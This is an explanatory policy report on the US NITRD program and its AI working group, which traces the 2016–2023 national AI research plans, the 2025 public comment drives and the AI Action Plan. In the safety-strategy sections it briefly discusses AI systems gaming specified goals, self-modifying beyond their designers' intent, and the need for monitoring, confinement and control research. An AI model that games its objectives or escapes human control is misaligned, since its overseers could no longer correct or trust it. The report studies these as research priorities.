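# NITRD and its AI Working Group in US Federal AI Planning

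## What NITRD is and how its AI working group fits into the government

US federal agencies coordinate their computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD). NITRD is not itself an agency, and its members, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, fund and run the research. Their representatives meet to compare plans, and a small staff office, the National Coordination Office (NCO), supports the meetings and produces the reports. One of NITRD's working groups deals with artificial intelligence. Through that group and the NCO, NITRD has helped write the government's national AI research plans, collected public comments for the White House and counted what agencies spend on AI research.

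The Congressional Research Service (2016), which does research for members of Congress, called NITRD the primary mechanism for coordinating the government's unclassified computing research. In April 2024 NITRD listed representatives from the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, but by the 2016 description, their classified work falls outside the program.

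### The 1991 Act and its later versions

The federal government first became interested in computing for problems such as calculating the trajectories of artillery shells and bombs, and later for simulating nuclear tests, breaking codes and modeling weather. Different departments do this work, each with its own mission and funding from Congress. Two departments can unknowingly pay for the same software, and neither may want to pay alone for a fast network that both would use.

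Congress addressed the problem in the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991*. According to the Act's current findings, several agencies already have computing programs, and better long-term "coordination, cooperation, and planning" would make those programs more effective. The Act therefore requires the president to run a single program across the agencies to support basic and applied research, give researchers access to the most advanced machines and networks, and train students.

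According to NITRD's own account of its legislation, the Act led to the High Performance Computing and Communications Program in early 1992. A short history by NITRD (2012) dates the NCO to September of that year. Congress amended the Act four times between 1998 and 2017, mostly to keep up with changes in technology. In 1998 it shifted attention from a planned national research network to the internet, which had overtaken the planned network. In 2007 it required program component areas, the subject categories under which agencies report their computing research budgets. In 2014 it asked agencies to develop a cybersecurity research plan through NITRD and its parent council and to update it every four years.

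The last major revision was section 105 of the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, dated January 6, 2017 in the U.S. Code. It gave the program its present name in law, although the NCO had used that name since July 2005. It also changed the program's subject from "high-performance computing" to "networking and information technology", a term that covers communications, software and the management of large data sets as well as the most powerful computers. Later amendments, the most recent in December 2022, kept that framework. The definition does not mention AI. NITRD's AI work is based on arrangements inside the White House and a separate 2021 law.

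### Who decides what

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is at the top of the hierarchy. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president on science, and NITRD's *Organization* page describes it as leading the coordination of science policy among agencies. The 1991 Act gives OSTP's director most of the formal powers over the program. The director sets goals and priorities, defines the program component areas, arranges the coordination and reports to Congress each year alongside the president's budget.

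The Act's language on funding is much weaker. It directs the director to "encourage and monitor" the agencies' efforts to devote enough resources and management attention to the program, but does not give the director power to move money between agencies. OSTP has a better chance of influencing spending through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget, because OSTP helps OMB with its annual review of research spending.

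The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is below OSTP. The president chairs it, and its members include cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large science programs. The council prepares research strategies that span several agencies and checks that science programs fit the president's goals. Most of the work happens further down, in committees that oversee subcommittees and working groups. The council can issue a strategy on the agencies' behalf, but the agencies have to carry it out and pay for it from their own budgets.

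One of those subcommittees manages NITRD. The subcommittee is part of the council's Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise. It brings together representatives of 23 member agencies, up from 18 in 2016, and officials from OSTP and OMB. It meets in person three times a year, and online as needed, to plan and review the program.

Many of the representatives on the 2024 list direct research at their own agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sent the director of its Information Innovation Office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the head of its Information Technology Laboratory, and NSF sent the acting head of its computing directorate. OMB's two representatives were program examiners from its energy branch. The members who direct research can carry out agreements within their own agencies, but they have no authority over other agencies.

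The NCO's director chairs the subcommittee jointly with a representative whom OSTP picks from the member agencies. When Marzullo (2015) testified to a House subcommittee as director of the NCO, the other chair was James Kurose of NSF.

The NCO is a support office that, according to NITRD, provides technical expertise, planning, meeting space and administrative help to the subcommittee and the working groups. It prepares the budget supplement, NITRD's annual report to Congress on computing research spending, and publishes strategic plans and workshop reports. It also assists the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, in its reviews of NITRD. The 1991 Act requires an independent committee to evaluate the program's funding and management and to report its recommendations to Congress at least once every three fiscal years.

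Control of the NCO appears to be split between the agencies it serves and the White House, though the arrangement may have changed since the sources were written. NITRD states that the subcommittee sets the office's budget, which gives those agencies control over its funding. The Wikipedia entry *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development* adds that member agencies fund NITRD's operations proportionally and that OSTP's director appoints the head of the NCO. An encyclopedia entry is weak authority for either point, but a job notice, *National Coordination Office for NITRD Seeks Director* (Drobnis, 2014), supports the White House connection by describing the post as a position on OSTP's staff.

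Specialists from the agencies meet in the interagency working groups. An appendix to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) documents their coordination by listing a handful of shared priorities for each group and the agencies' projects under each priority. Most of the networking group's entries name a single agency. A few are joint, such as work on open standards for mobile networks that involves the Defense and Homeland Security departments, NIST and two communications agencies.

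Some entries fit their heading loosely. Under a priority on cloud infrastructure, the National Institutes of Health listed a program that uses health records to find patients at risk of alcohol use disorder. The institutes are unlikely to have started that project because of the networking group's priority. More likely, they already had it and looked for a heading to put it under. Agencies can still use such a list to learn what others are doing, but it is not evidence that the group directed the work.

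The budget procedure in the 1991 Act shows most plainly that the agencies control their own money. Each participating agency sends OMB its own request for appropriations, along with a report that identifies its computing research and the share of the request that would pay for it. OMB reviews these reports against the program's goals and puts a statement of each agency's share in the president's budget. Congress then decides what to appropriate. NITRD's goals can influence OMB's review if an examiner chooses to press them, but the NITRD subcommittee never holds a common research fund to divide among the agencies.

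### The AI working group

The Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Interagency Working Group dates from 2018. According to NITRD, 32 agencies take part, which is more than the subcommittee's 23 members; agencies outside NITRD's formal membership can join in its work. In October 2026 the group had four co-chairs:

- a program manager for advanced scientific computing at the Department of Energy's Office of Science;
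- the leader of the Data Sciences Group at NASA's Ames Research Center;
- an acting senior advisor in NSF's computing directorate;
- a senior advisor for risk management at NIST.

NITRD lists only four requests for information and two workshops that the group has coordinated. The requests, which are Federal Register notices inviting written comments from the public, date from 2018, 2022 and 2025 (two that year). The workshops were both held in the summer of 2019, one on AI and cybersecurity and the other on AI and the radio spectrum. The latest item on the list is the April 2025 request.

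Although the group belongs to NITRD, it has also taken work from two other NSTC bodies. Lynne Parker, then OSTP's assistant director for AI, described how the three bodies divided the work in a 2019 slide presentation, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The Select Committee on AI consisted of the most senior federal research leaders and advised the White House on priorities. The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee, one level above the working group, consisted of senior officials with authority over AI research budgets and carried out the Select Committee's decisions. The working group consisted of AI experts from across the agencies, and Parker called it a "community of practice", a group of specialists who share what they know.

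In November 2025 NITRD still described the working group as supporting tasks from both NSTC bodies and carrying forward the 2023 version of the national AI research plan. At that time, the group's page listed the plan's nine strategies as the group's own priorities, including one on the safety and security of AI systems. By October 2026 NITRD had removed the strategies and all mention of the two bodies, leaving no research priorities on the group's page. The removal does not prove that the bodies had stopped meeting or that the group had dropped the priorities.

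### The National AI Initiative Act

In January 2021, Congress gave AI coordination its own legal basis by enacting the National AI Initiative Act, codified in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code. Section 9412 requires OSTP's director to set up or designate a National AI Initiative Office. The office gives technical and administrative support to the initiative's committees, serves as the point of contact on federal AI activities and reaches out to the public. Agencies may lend it staff. Its role resembles the NCO's, but it is legally separate.

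Section 9413 requires an Interagency Committee under the NSTC. The director of OSTP co-chairs it with a representative of the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, which rotate annually. Congress allowed OSTP to designate an existing body as the committee. OSTP chose the Select Committee in January 2021, so the working group came to serve a committee whose duties are set by law.

The most important of those duties is planning. The Interagency Committee had two years from January 1, 2021 to develop a strategic plan for AI, and it must update the plan "not less than every 3 years", so after the 2023 update, the next was due in 2026. The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will, among other things, choose the areas of AI research that need federal money, provide data and computing facilities, and support research on ethical, legal, safety and security questions.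 The section sets no minimum funding for safety research.

The committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year, with enough balance across the initiative to meet its goals, and send Congress an annual report on spending. This goes further than the 1991 Act, under which agencies report their separate requests, but OMB and Congress can ignore the proposal. The initiative expires on January 1, 2031.

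The two systems overlap in practice. The fiscal 2025 budget supplement carried the names of both NITRD and the National AI Initiative Office, and was a joint report of the NITRD subcommittee and the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee.

### One group on the list, under two names

That supplement's November 2024 appendix lists ten interagency working groups, which cover AI, large networks, wireless spectrum, networked physical systems, cybersecurity, privacy, high-end computing, robotics, big data and digital health. In November 2026, NITRD's *Coordination Areas* page listed only the AI working group.

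The page does not explain what happened to the other nine working groups. NITRD may have closed them, merged them or only cut down its website, and the page's introduction still uses the plural "working groups". AI appears to be the only subject for which NITRD now advertises a working group, which fits the White House's attention to AI, but coordination on the other subjects may still be continuing.

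The AI group's name has also changed on its own page, to the "Super Intelligence R&D" working group, but the *Coordination Areas* page still had the old name a month later. An executive order probably prompted the change. President Trump told the United Nations on September 22, 2026 that US documents would replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). A week later he signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made the new term official policy.

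The order's central passage says that, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", the executive branch is to use the new term and "will not acknowledge" the old one (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The order covers websites, reports, official letters and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). NITRD gives no reason for renaming its group, but the timing and the order's coverage of agency websites strongly suggest that the order prompted the change.

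The new name does not indicate a new research mission. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. In ordinary technical use, "superintelligence" means a system that surpasses human abilities, so a reader could easily take the group for a program to build or study such systems. NITRD's page supports the conclusion that only the name is new, since it gives the "Super Intelligence" group the same founding year and the same 32 agencies as the AI group and still lists the old requests for comment under their original titles, each containing "Artificial Intelligence".

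Other agencies have also mixed the terms. Giella found both terms on a State Department page and in an Energy Department announcement of research awards. An executive order cannot rewrite statutes. This order gave OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing legal definition. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded in December that Congress would not use the new term for AI in general.

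## What the national AI research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 asked for

The government's first national plan for AI research is older than NITRD's AI working group. In May 2016 the Obama administration announced an NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, and on June 15 the subcommittee directed NITRD to write a plan. NITRD had several working groups that dealt with parts of AI but none devoted to it, so it formed a temporary Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The task force finished the plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), in about four months. It became the basis for updates in 2019 and 2023.

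All three versions set priorities for federally funded research, whether federal laboratories or universities carry it out. They leave AI regulation to other documents.

### Who wrote the plans

Lynne Parker, then at NSF, co-chaired the 2016 task force with Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Ten more members came from other agencies and OSTP, and Faisal D'Souza of the NCO coordinated the work. One member, Michael Garris of NIST, also co-chaired the subcommittee that had ordered the plan. The task force used published research, discussions at public meetings, comments that OSTP had collected on AI in general, and an OMB survey of agencies that fund computing research.

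The working group existed by the time of the first update. In August 2018 the Trump administration told the Select Committee on AI, the most senior of the NSTC's AI bodies, to revise the 2016 plan. The committee began with a request for information, published in the Federal Register that September as 83 FR 48655. NSF issued the notice on behalf of the Select Committee and to support the NCO, according to the response from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2018). The request drew nearly 50 responses from researchers, professional societies, advocacy groups and others. Agencies also assessed the 2016 plan themselves during this time. The Select Committee, the machine learning subcommittee and the working group then reviewed the responses and agency assessments together, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence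 Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019).

Accounts differ on who led the 2019 update. An NSF announcement, which AIwire reprinted as *NSF, Federal Partners Update National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), credited the Select Committee. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), which the working group helped to write, describes the working group as "spearheading" the update. Both accounts could be right if the committee's senior officials commissioned and issued the update while the working group's specialists did most of the drafting.

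The 2023 update was certainly made that way. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is a report of the Select Committee, but it also names the 27 people on its writing team. Ten of them worked at NIST. The team included all three co-chairs of the working group and D'Souza, who was by then also executive secretary of the machine learning subcommittee. Defense and intelligence agencies had a smaller part than in 2016, when the task force included people from IARPA, DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The only member of the 2023 team from a defense agency came from the Missile Defense Agency.

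OSTP had asked for comments on that update in February 2022 (87 FR 5876) and received more than 60 responses. Most discussed either the ethical, legal and social effects of AI or its safety and security.

Public comments have led to additions to the plan but no removals. Many of the 2018 respondents wanted the government to work more closely with companies, and the 2019 update added a strategy on this. None of the respondents asked the government to drop an existing strategy.

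NITRD's formal position weakened over the three versions, though its people kept doing the work. Its subcommittee was on the title page in 2016, but the Select Committee replaced it on the covers of both updates. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, signed the letter introducing the 2019 version.

### From seven strategies to nine

The 2016 plan has seven strategies, in no order of importance:

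1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the national AI research workforce needs.

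The task force chose these subjects because it thought companies would neglect them. It expected industry to keep increasing its spending on AI, but to spend too little on research whose benefits go to the public or take decades to arrive.

The 2019 update added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the government and the private sector, and the 2023 update added a ninth, on international collaboration. The titles of the original seven strategies barely changed. The 2019 update also kept the text under those titles almost as it was and put new material in shaded boxes above it, while the 2023 update rewrote the text.

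In the 2016 strategy, the task force described general-purpose AI as an old ambition that existing systems were nowhere near achieving. The 2023 team discussed GPT-4 and other foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. It wanted research on these models' invented answers and biases.

In 2016 the ethics strategy was largely about engineering, particularly how to build ethical reasoning into a machine. One design the 2016 plan described pairs the main AI system with a separate monitor that judges whether each action is legal and ethical. By 2023 the strategy was mainly about people and institutions: who is responsible when a profession relies on AI, whether poorer communities benefit from it, and how it affects working conditions. The 2023 plan also raised the idea of a review board that could steer researchers away from questions likely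 to lead to harm without any clear benefit.

The datasets strategy grew to include computing power. A box in the 2019 version noted a national need for shared computing resources. The 2023 version has a subsection on them and refers to plans for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computers and data. The writing team worried that scientists were leaving universities for companies with better computers. The title of the workforce strategy still mentions only the aim to "better understand" needs, but the 2023 text also covers retraining workers and attracting talent from abroad.

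### The safety strategy in three versions

Strategy 4, on safety and security, is the clearest case of a fixed title over changing contents. The 2016 version lists four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- They work in environments too complex to test fully.
- They may keep learning after release and so behave unpredictably.
- Their programmed goals may not match what the programmer intended.
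- Their performance depends on how people use them.

The task force then called for work on explanation, trust, verification, defense against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". A footnote cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, so the task force was following the technical safety research of the time.

**Verification.** In 2016 the task force distinguished verification, which shows that a system meets its formal specification, from validation, which shows that it meets the user's needs. It also suggested that systems running on their own for long periods might have to diagnose and repair themselves. The 2019 plan set a stricter standard, which was to show that a system "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more", but acknowledged that "technical solutions for these AI safety and security problems remain elusive".

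In 2023 the central question became "what level of testing is sufficient" before deploying a system whose behavior varies or that nobody can fully explain. The 2023 strategy proposed formal proofs of safety, new programming languages, and methods for testing large systems whose parts may each work alone but fail together. These proposals are the most useful part of the strategy because an agency could turn each one into a research program.

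**Robustness against attacks.** The 2016 plan covered attackers who contaminate training data, change an algorithm or alter an object slightly so that a system misidentifies it. The 2019 plan added attacks that extract private information from a model, and asked for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attackers. The 2023 plan added red teaming, in which trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also warned that developers rely on a small number of software tools, so an attacker who compromised one could reach many AI systems.

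**Value alignment and self-improving systems.** Here the plan lost detail. The 2016 task force considered that AI might one day be capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. It named four lines of research in response:

- monitoring built into the system, to check that its behavior still fits its designers' original goals;
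- confinement, to prevent the release of a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- values that are "provably resistant to self-modification".

The 2019 update reprinted this passage unchanged. It added, in a new box above the passage, that methods for evaluating and containing AI must keep pace with AI's capabilities.

The 2023 update has none of the four in its safety strategy. Alignment appears there only in a list of open questions about security, as a need for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment". The update also lists specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task people wanted, as a long-term risk, although the 2016 plan had listed the closely related problem of badly specified goals among ordinary difficulties.

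The 2023 safety strategy is the first to use the term "existential risk". It refers to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or in some other way. The passage is one short paragraph. It ends by stating that the long-term risks are "difficult to quantify currently and need additional research", but does not suggest what the research should be.

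The 2023 plan describes the danger more gravely than the 2016 plan does but gives agencies less guidance on it. A program manager could have based a call for proposals on the 2016 passage, but not on the 2023 one. The 2023 plan's first strategy also encourages agencies to work toward general-purpose AI, without requiring progress on safety first.

### What the plans required of agencies

The plans required very little. The 2016 plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies", and leaves them to pursue priorities that suit their missions, legal powers and budgets. Kratsios made the same point in his 2019 letter but added that the plan set an expectation for federal AI research as a whole. None of the three versions of the safety strategy sets aside money, fixes a deadline or makes a particular agency answerable for a result. The 2016 task force did say that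 "detailed roadmaps" should follow to put the plan into practice, and the 2019 update repeated that sentence word for word.

The 2023 update added a page of metrics, as the National AI Initiative Act required. They include:

- the level of investment in AI research and in AI education;
- the number of programs that several agencies run together;
- the number and diversity of people using the National AI Research Resource;
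- the number of federally supported AI testbeds in a NITRD inventory.

No metric has a target value, and none concerns safety. If an agency doubled its spending on AI for weather forecasting and ended its work on verification, the investment metric could still go up. The metrics measure money and activity, so Congress could not use them to learn whether anyone had answered the questions in the plan.

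Presidents can also press agencies through executive orders. President Trump's February 2019 order on AI, which the 2019 plan quotes, required the heads of research agencies to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority" and to take this into account in their budget proposals. The order had more force than the plan, but it covered AI in general and applied only as far as AI suited each agency's mission, so an agency could comply without funding any safety research.

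### Whether agencies acted because of the plans

The government's main evidence that agencies followed the 2023 plan is the 2020–2024 progress report, which the working group and the machine learning subcommittee issued in July 2024. It describes agency projects under each of the nine strategies, and its introduction calls this work as a whole a "comprehensive response" to the 2023 update. Seven of the report's twelve writers had also been on the team that wrote the plan, so it was not an outside evaluation.

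A table in the report marks which of 21 agencies and offices contributed to each strategy. Eighteen have a mark for long-term research and eleven for safety and security. A mark stands for "some level of effort", so it could mean a large research program or a few meetings.

The report shows that agencies were working on safety. DARPA tested a system that warns pilots of objects on or near a runway, and recorded no false alarms or missed objects in eight flights. NSF, together with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, paid for research on learning systems whose safety can be established with high confidence. NIST set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute and a consortium of more than 200 members to develop ways to measure AI safety.

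It is much harder to show that the plan caused any of this. The report presents the work as a response to the May 2023 plan, but it covers work from 2020 onward. The strategy on international collaboration was new in that plan, yet one of the examples under it is a workshop that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supported in South Korea in October 2022, seven months before the plan was published.

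In December 2018, IARPA announced TrojAI, which looks for hidden behaviors that an attacker has planted in a model. In February 2019, DARPA announced GARD, which develops defenses against attempts to deceive AI systems. The 2019 plan listed both programs as recent efforts in support of Strategy 4. Five years later, the progress report cited them as part of the response to the 2023 update.

The 2016 plan names contaminated training data and altered objects as research problems, so it could have prompted the two programs. But the director of IARPA co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan, and DARPA had a member on the task force. The agencies may have written their existing interests into the plan and then funded them. NITRD's summary of the *2016–2019 Progress Report* fits that explanation, since it describes agencies investing in areas "consistent with the unique missions of each agency".

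Better evidence would be a funding call that cited the plan, a budget request that changed after its release, or a project that an agency dropped because the plan ranked it low. The progress report's safety chapter contains no such evidence. It does trace some work, such as the risk assessments that nine agencies sent to the Department of Homeland Security, to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

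None of the projects in the report's safety chapter deals explicitly with self-modifying AI or existential risk, on which the 2023 team had said more research was needed. Judging by the published evidence, the response to the plan was not comprehensive, but some agency may have funded such research, since the report excludes classified work and does not claim to be complete.

The plans' best-documented effect is on the bureaucracy. In 2016 the task force noted that NITRD had no working group for AI and recommended a framework for coordinating agencies' research. The 2019 update presents the three-level structure of Select Committee, subcommittee and working group as the government's way of carrying out that recommendation. The 2016 plan therefore helped to create the working group, which then worked on the 2019 and 2023 plans.

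### The case for a plan that binds nobody

Early published reactions to the 2019 update did not criticize its lack of force. The Computing Community Consortium (2019), which had answered the 2018 request for comments, wrote that the 2016 plan "laid a critical foundation" for federal priorities. *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), a note by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), highlighted the strategies on ethics, safety and standards. The complaints that the government recorded from the 2018 comments were about coverage, chiefly that the 2016 plan needed more on trustworthy AI and on work with companies.

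In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the "previous administration's" plan to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). It too objected to the plan's priorities but not to its being voluntary.

There are good reasons to keep such a plan broad. Congress funds each agency for that agency's own purposes, and directing the National Institutes of Health to study runway safety, for example, would waste its staff's expertise. Detailed targets also go out of date, and nobody on the 2016 task force could have set sensible ones for large language models. A plan that threatens no agency's budget is also easier to keep when a new president takes office, which may be why the original seven strategies survived under Obama, Trump and Biden.

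Those reasons are strongest for research that some agency already wants to do. The Department of Transportation will study automated vehicles, and DARPA will study attacks on military AI, whether or not a national plan encourages them. The reasons are weaker for long-term safety research, which is no agency's main mission and whose benefits would be spread across the government and the public. The 2016 task force argued that companies underinvest in such research. Agencies with their own missions and limited budgets have much the same incentive to underinvest, and a voluntary plan does little to change it.

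## How NITRD gathered public comments in 2025 and what became of them

In 2025 the NCO ran two public consultations on AI for the White House, less than three months apart. The first was for the AI Action Plan, which covers energy, exports and regulation as well as research. The second was for a new version of the strategic plan, which covers research only. The administration published the AI Action Plan in July, but does not appear to have published the new strategic plan by early December 2026.

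| | AI Action Plan | New strategic plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Register notice | 90 FR 9088 | 90 FR 17835 |
| Open for comment | February 6 to March 15, 2025 | April 29 to May 29, 2025 |
| Comments posted | April 24, 2025 | June 11, 2025 |
| Number posted | 10,068 | 332 or 333 |
| Resulting plan | July 23, 2025 | None found by early December 2026 |

### From executive order to AI Action Plan

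On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan within 180 days. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order assigned the plan to Michael Kratsios and other members of the administration. Two weeks later, the NCO published a request for information on behalf of OSTP. It asked which policy actions should come first to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from holding back private companies. The NCO invited comments from universities, industry groups, companies, state, local and tribal governments, and anyone else interested.

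NITRD also credits NSF with publishing this request. NSF's part was probably formal, since it was supporting the NCO when it issued the 2018 notice on the strategic plan. Forty days after the deadline, the NCO posted the 10,068 responses it judged relevant. In the meantime, the Senate had confirmed Kratsios as OSTP's director.

OSTP led the writing of the plan and oversees how agencies carry it out. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research center CSET, credits the plan to Kratsios; David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his second role as national security adviser. NITRD's documented part was to collect and publish the comments. Its staff may also have sorted or summarized them for OSTP, but NITRD's announcements do not mention this.

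### Whether the comments changed the plan

The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), contains the strongest official statement about the comments' influence. In it, the committee's staff write that the plan "incorporates the feedback from more than 10,000 public comments". They cite a White House article announcing how many comments had arrived. That article dates from April 2025, three months before the plan came out, so it cannot show how the comments affected the plan.

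The total is also a poor guide to public opinion. People and organizations chose whether to respond, and NITRD's announcement does not break the responses down by type of author. A trade association with hundreds of member companies counts as one response, as does a person who wrote a single paragraph.

The Interconnects newsletter post *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* was written by someone who helped write the official comment from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. He also had "some private discussions with White House staff" about the state of AI. Ai2 specializes in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the AI Action Plan strongly supports them. The comment or the conversations may have contributed to that support, but the White House may have favored open models anyway.

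After the plan's release, NSF announced $75 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science, with another $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. The House committee's staff called the project consistent with the plan. The award shows that Ai2 and the administration shared some goals, but it doesn't show that Ai2's comment persuaded anyone.

Critics of the plan included Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She said that the plan resembled a wish list for the biggest AI companies. Her remark appears in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM*, along with praise for the plan from OpenAI's chief policy officer. West's description fits the plan's sections on deregulation and data centers better than its support for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, which limits what American chipmakers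 can sell. A company's satisfaction with the plan is not evidence that its written comment had any effect.

The influence of the 2018 consultation is easier to trace, since the 2019 plan added a strategy on working with companies that many respondents had requested. To show that comments also shaped the AI Action Plan, someone would need to find a proposal that first appeared in the comments, or a draft that changed after they arrived. A match between a submission and the final text is not enough when the submitter could also have made the proposal directly to the White House.

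### The second request

In the second notice, on rewriting the 2023 strategic plan, the NCO asked commenters to focus on the federal government's "unique role" in AI research over the next three to five years. The NCO was again acting on OSTP's behalf, although the House committee's staff attribute the notice to NSF.

NITRD reported 332 responses in its announcement and 333 on the page where it posted them. Staff had removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, so the number received was probably higher. Either figure is more than five times the number OSTP received for the 2023 update but about 3 percent of the number for the AI Action Plan.

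The smaller number may reflect the narrower subject rather than less interest in research. Under the notice, OSTP would also consider responses to the first request, so anyone who had already written about research had little reason to write again.

NITRD's descriptions of the two requests mention dominance, innovation and security but not AI safety, though respondents could still raise safety. Those who answered the second request wrote before the administration released its AI Action Plan in July, so they could not comment on the plan's research priorities.

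### What the AI Action Plan asks of federal research

The plan's research recommendations are proposals to agencies and have no budgets of their own. Three of them concern the next strategic plan, according to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The first recommendation is that OSTP lead a new strategic plan "to guide Federal AI research investments". America's AI Action Plan puts this in its section on open-weight models, an odd place for a strategic plan that covers all federal AI research. The recommendation does not mention NITRD or its working group, though OSTP could still have them draft the strategic plan, as they did for earlier versions.

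The second concerns basic science and calls for priority for "theoretical, computational, and experimental research" that could lead to new approaches and more capable systems. Future breakthroughs were expected to change AI as much as large language models had, and the aim was for the United States to make them. This continues the first strategy of the earlier plans, on long-term research, with more emphasis on making discoveries before other countries do.

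The third is the most important for AI safety. It asks the strategic plan to give priority to "fundamental advancements" in three fields, which the House committee's staff define as follows:

- interpretability, or understanding how AI systems work;
- control, or making sure that AI systems remain under human control;
- robustness, or withstanding attacks by adversaries.

The reason given was military as much as scientific. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and the model hard for commanders to rely on "where lives are at stake".

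This is a clearer research instruction than the 2023 plan's paragraph on existential risk, and research on control could include the built-in monitoring and confinement that the 2016 plan proposed. But the Action Plan justifies the research by the government's need to depend on the systems it uses. An agency could follow the instruction by making a targeting system more reliable, without ever studying whether a highly capable AI might pursue goals of its own.

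The Action Plan also recommends work that can begin before there is a strategic plan. DARPA would run a technology program on the same three fields, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Several agencies would organize a hackathon in which academic researchers test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods for evaluating models.

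Other recommendations call for automated laboratories, better access to computing through the National AI Research Resource, and a requirement that federally funded researchers disclose nonsensitive datasets that their AI models use. The NSTC's Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee, which NITRD's working group has supported, was assigned to recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training AI.

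### The strategic plan that has not appeared

The April 2025 notice referred to a "2025" strategic plan, but none appeared that year. In June 2026, NITRD's list of news and publications included its recent strategies on privacy and big data but no new AI plan. The White House's list of the ten latest OSTP items in early December 2026, which went back to May 22, did not include one either.

A press report from the summer also suggests that the strategic plan had not been published. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Alina Maria Stan (2026) wrote on August 20 of "the AI plan OSTP still owes". In the article's introduction, Stan does not name the plan but expects it to settle how the government will treat open-weight models. The strategic plan fits best, because the AI Action Plan had requested it under the heading of open-weight models and had itself been out for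 more than a year.

NITRD's AI working group page is weaker evidence because in October 2026 it listed the requests for comment but none of the finished strategic plans, not even the three that are known to exist. A new plan could have come out without appearing there. It could also have a different title, since the September 2026 executive order changed the government's term for AI. Still, OSTP had good reason to announce a national plan that the president's AI policy had called for, and its latest news includes no such announcement.

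Under the three-year limit in the National AI Initiative Act, the new plan was due in May 2026 and was about seven months late by December. It has also taken longer than the previous update, which OSTP published 15 months after asking for comments in February 2022. By December 2026, more than 19 months had passed since the April 2025 request for comments on the new plan.

Because of the delay, agencies still have only the 2023 plan, which the administration wants to replace. This may change little for most agencies, because earlier plans left them free to choose their own research. The delay matters more for interpretability and control. The AI Action Plan relied on the new strategic plan to make those fields a priority across the government. Until that plan is published, they have only the Action Plan's narrower recommendations to DARPA and a few other agencies.

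### The documents that set priorities instead

While the strategic plan was pending, the White House used annual budget memos to tell agencies what research it wanted. OMB's director, Russell Vought, and Kratsios sent the first on September 23, 2025, as guidance for fiscal 2027 (Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*). AI and quantum computing topped the memo's priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Vought and Kratsios told agencies to concentrate on "targeted transformational investments" in these and other fields, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and space exploration.

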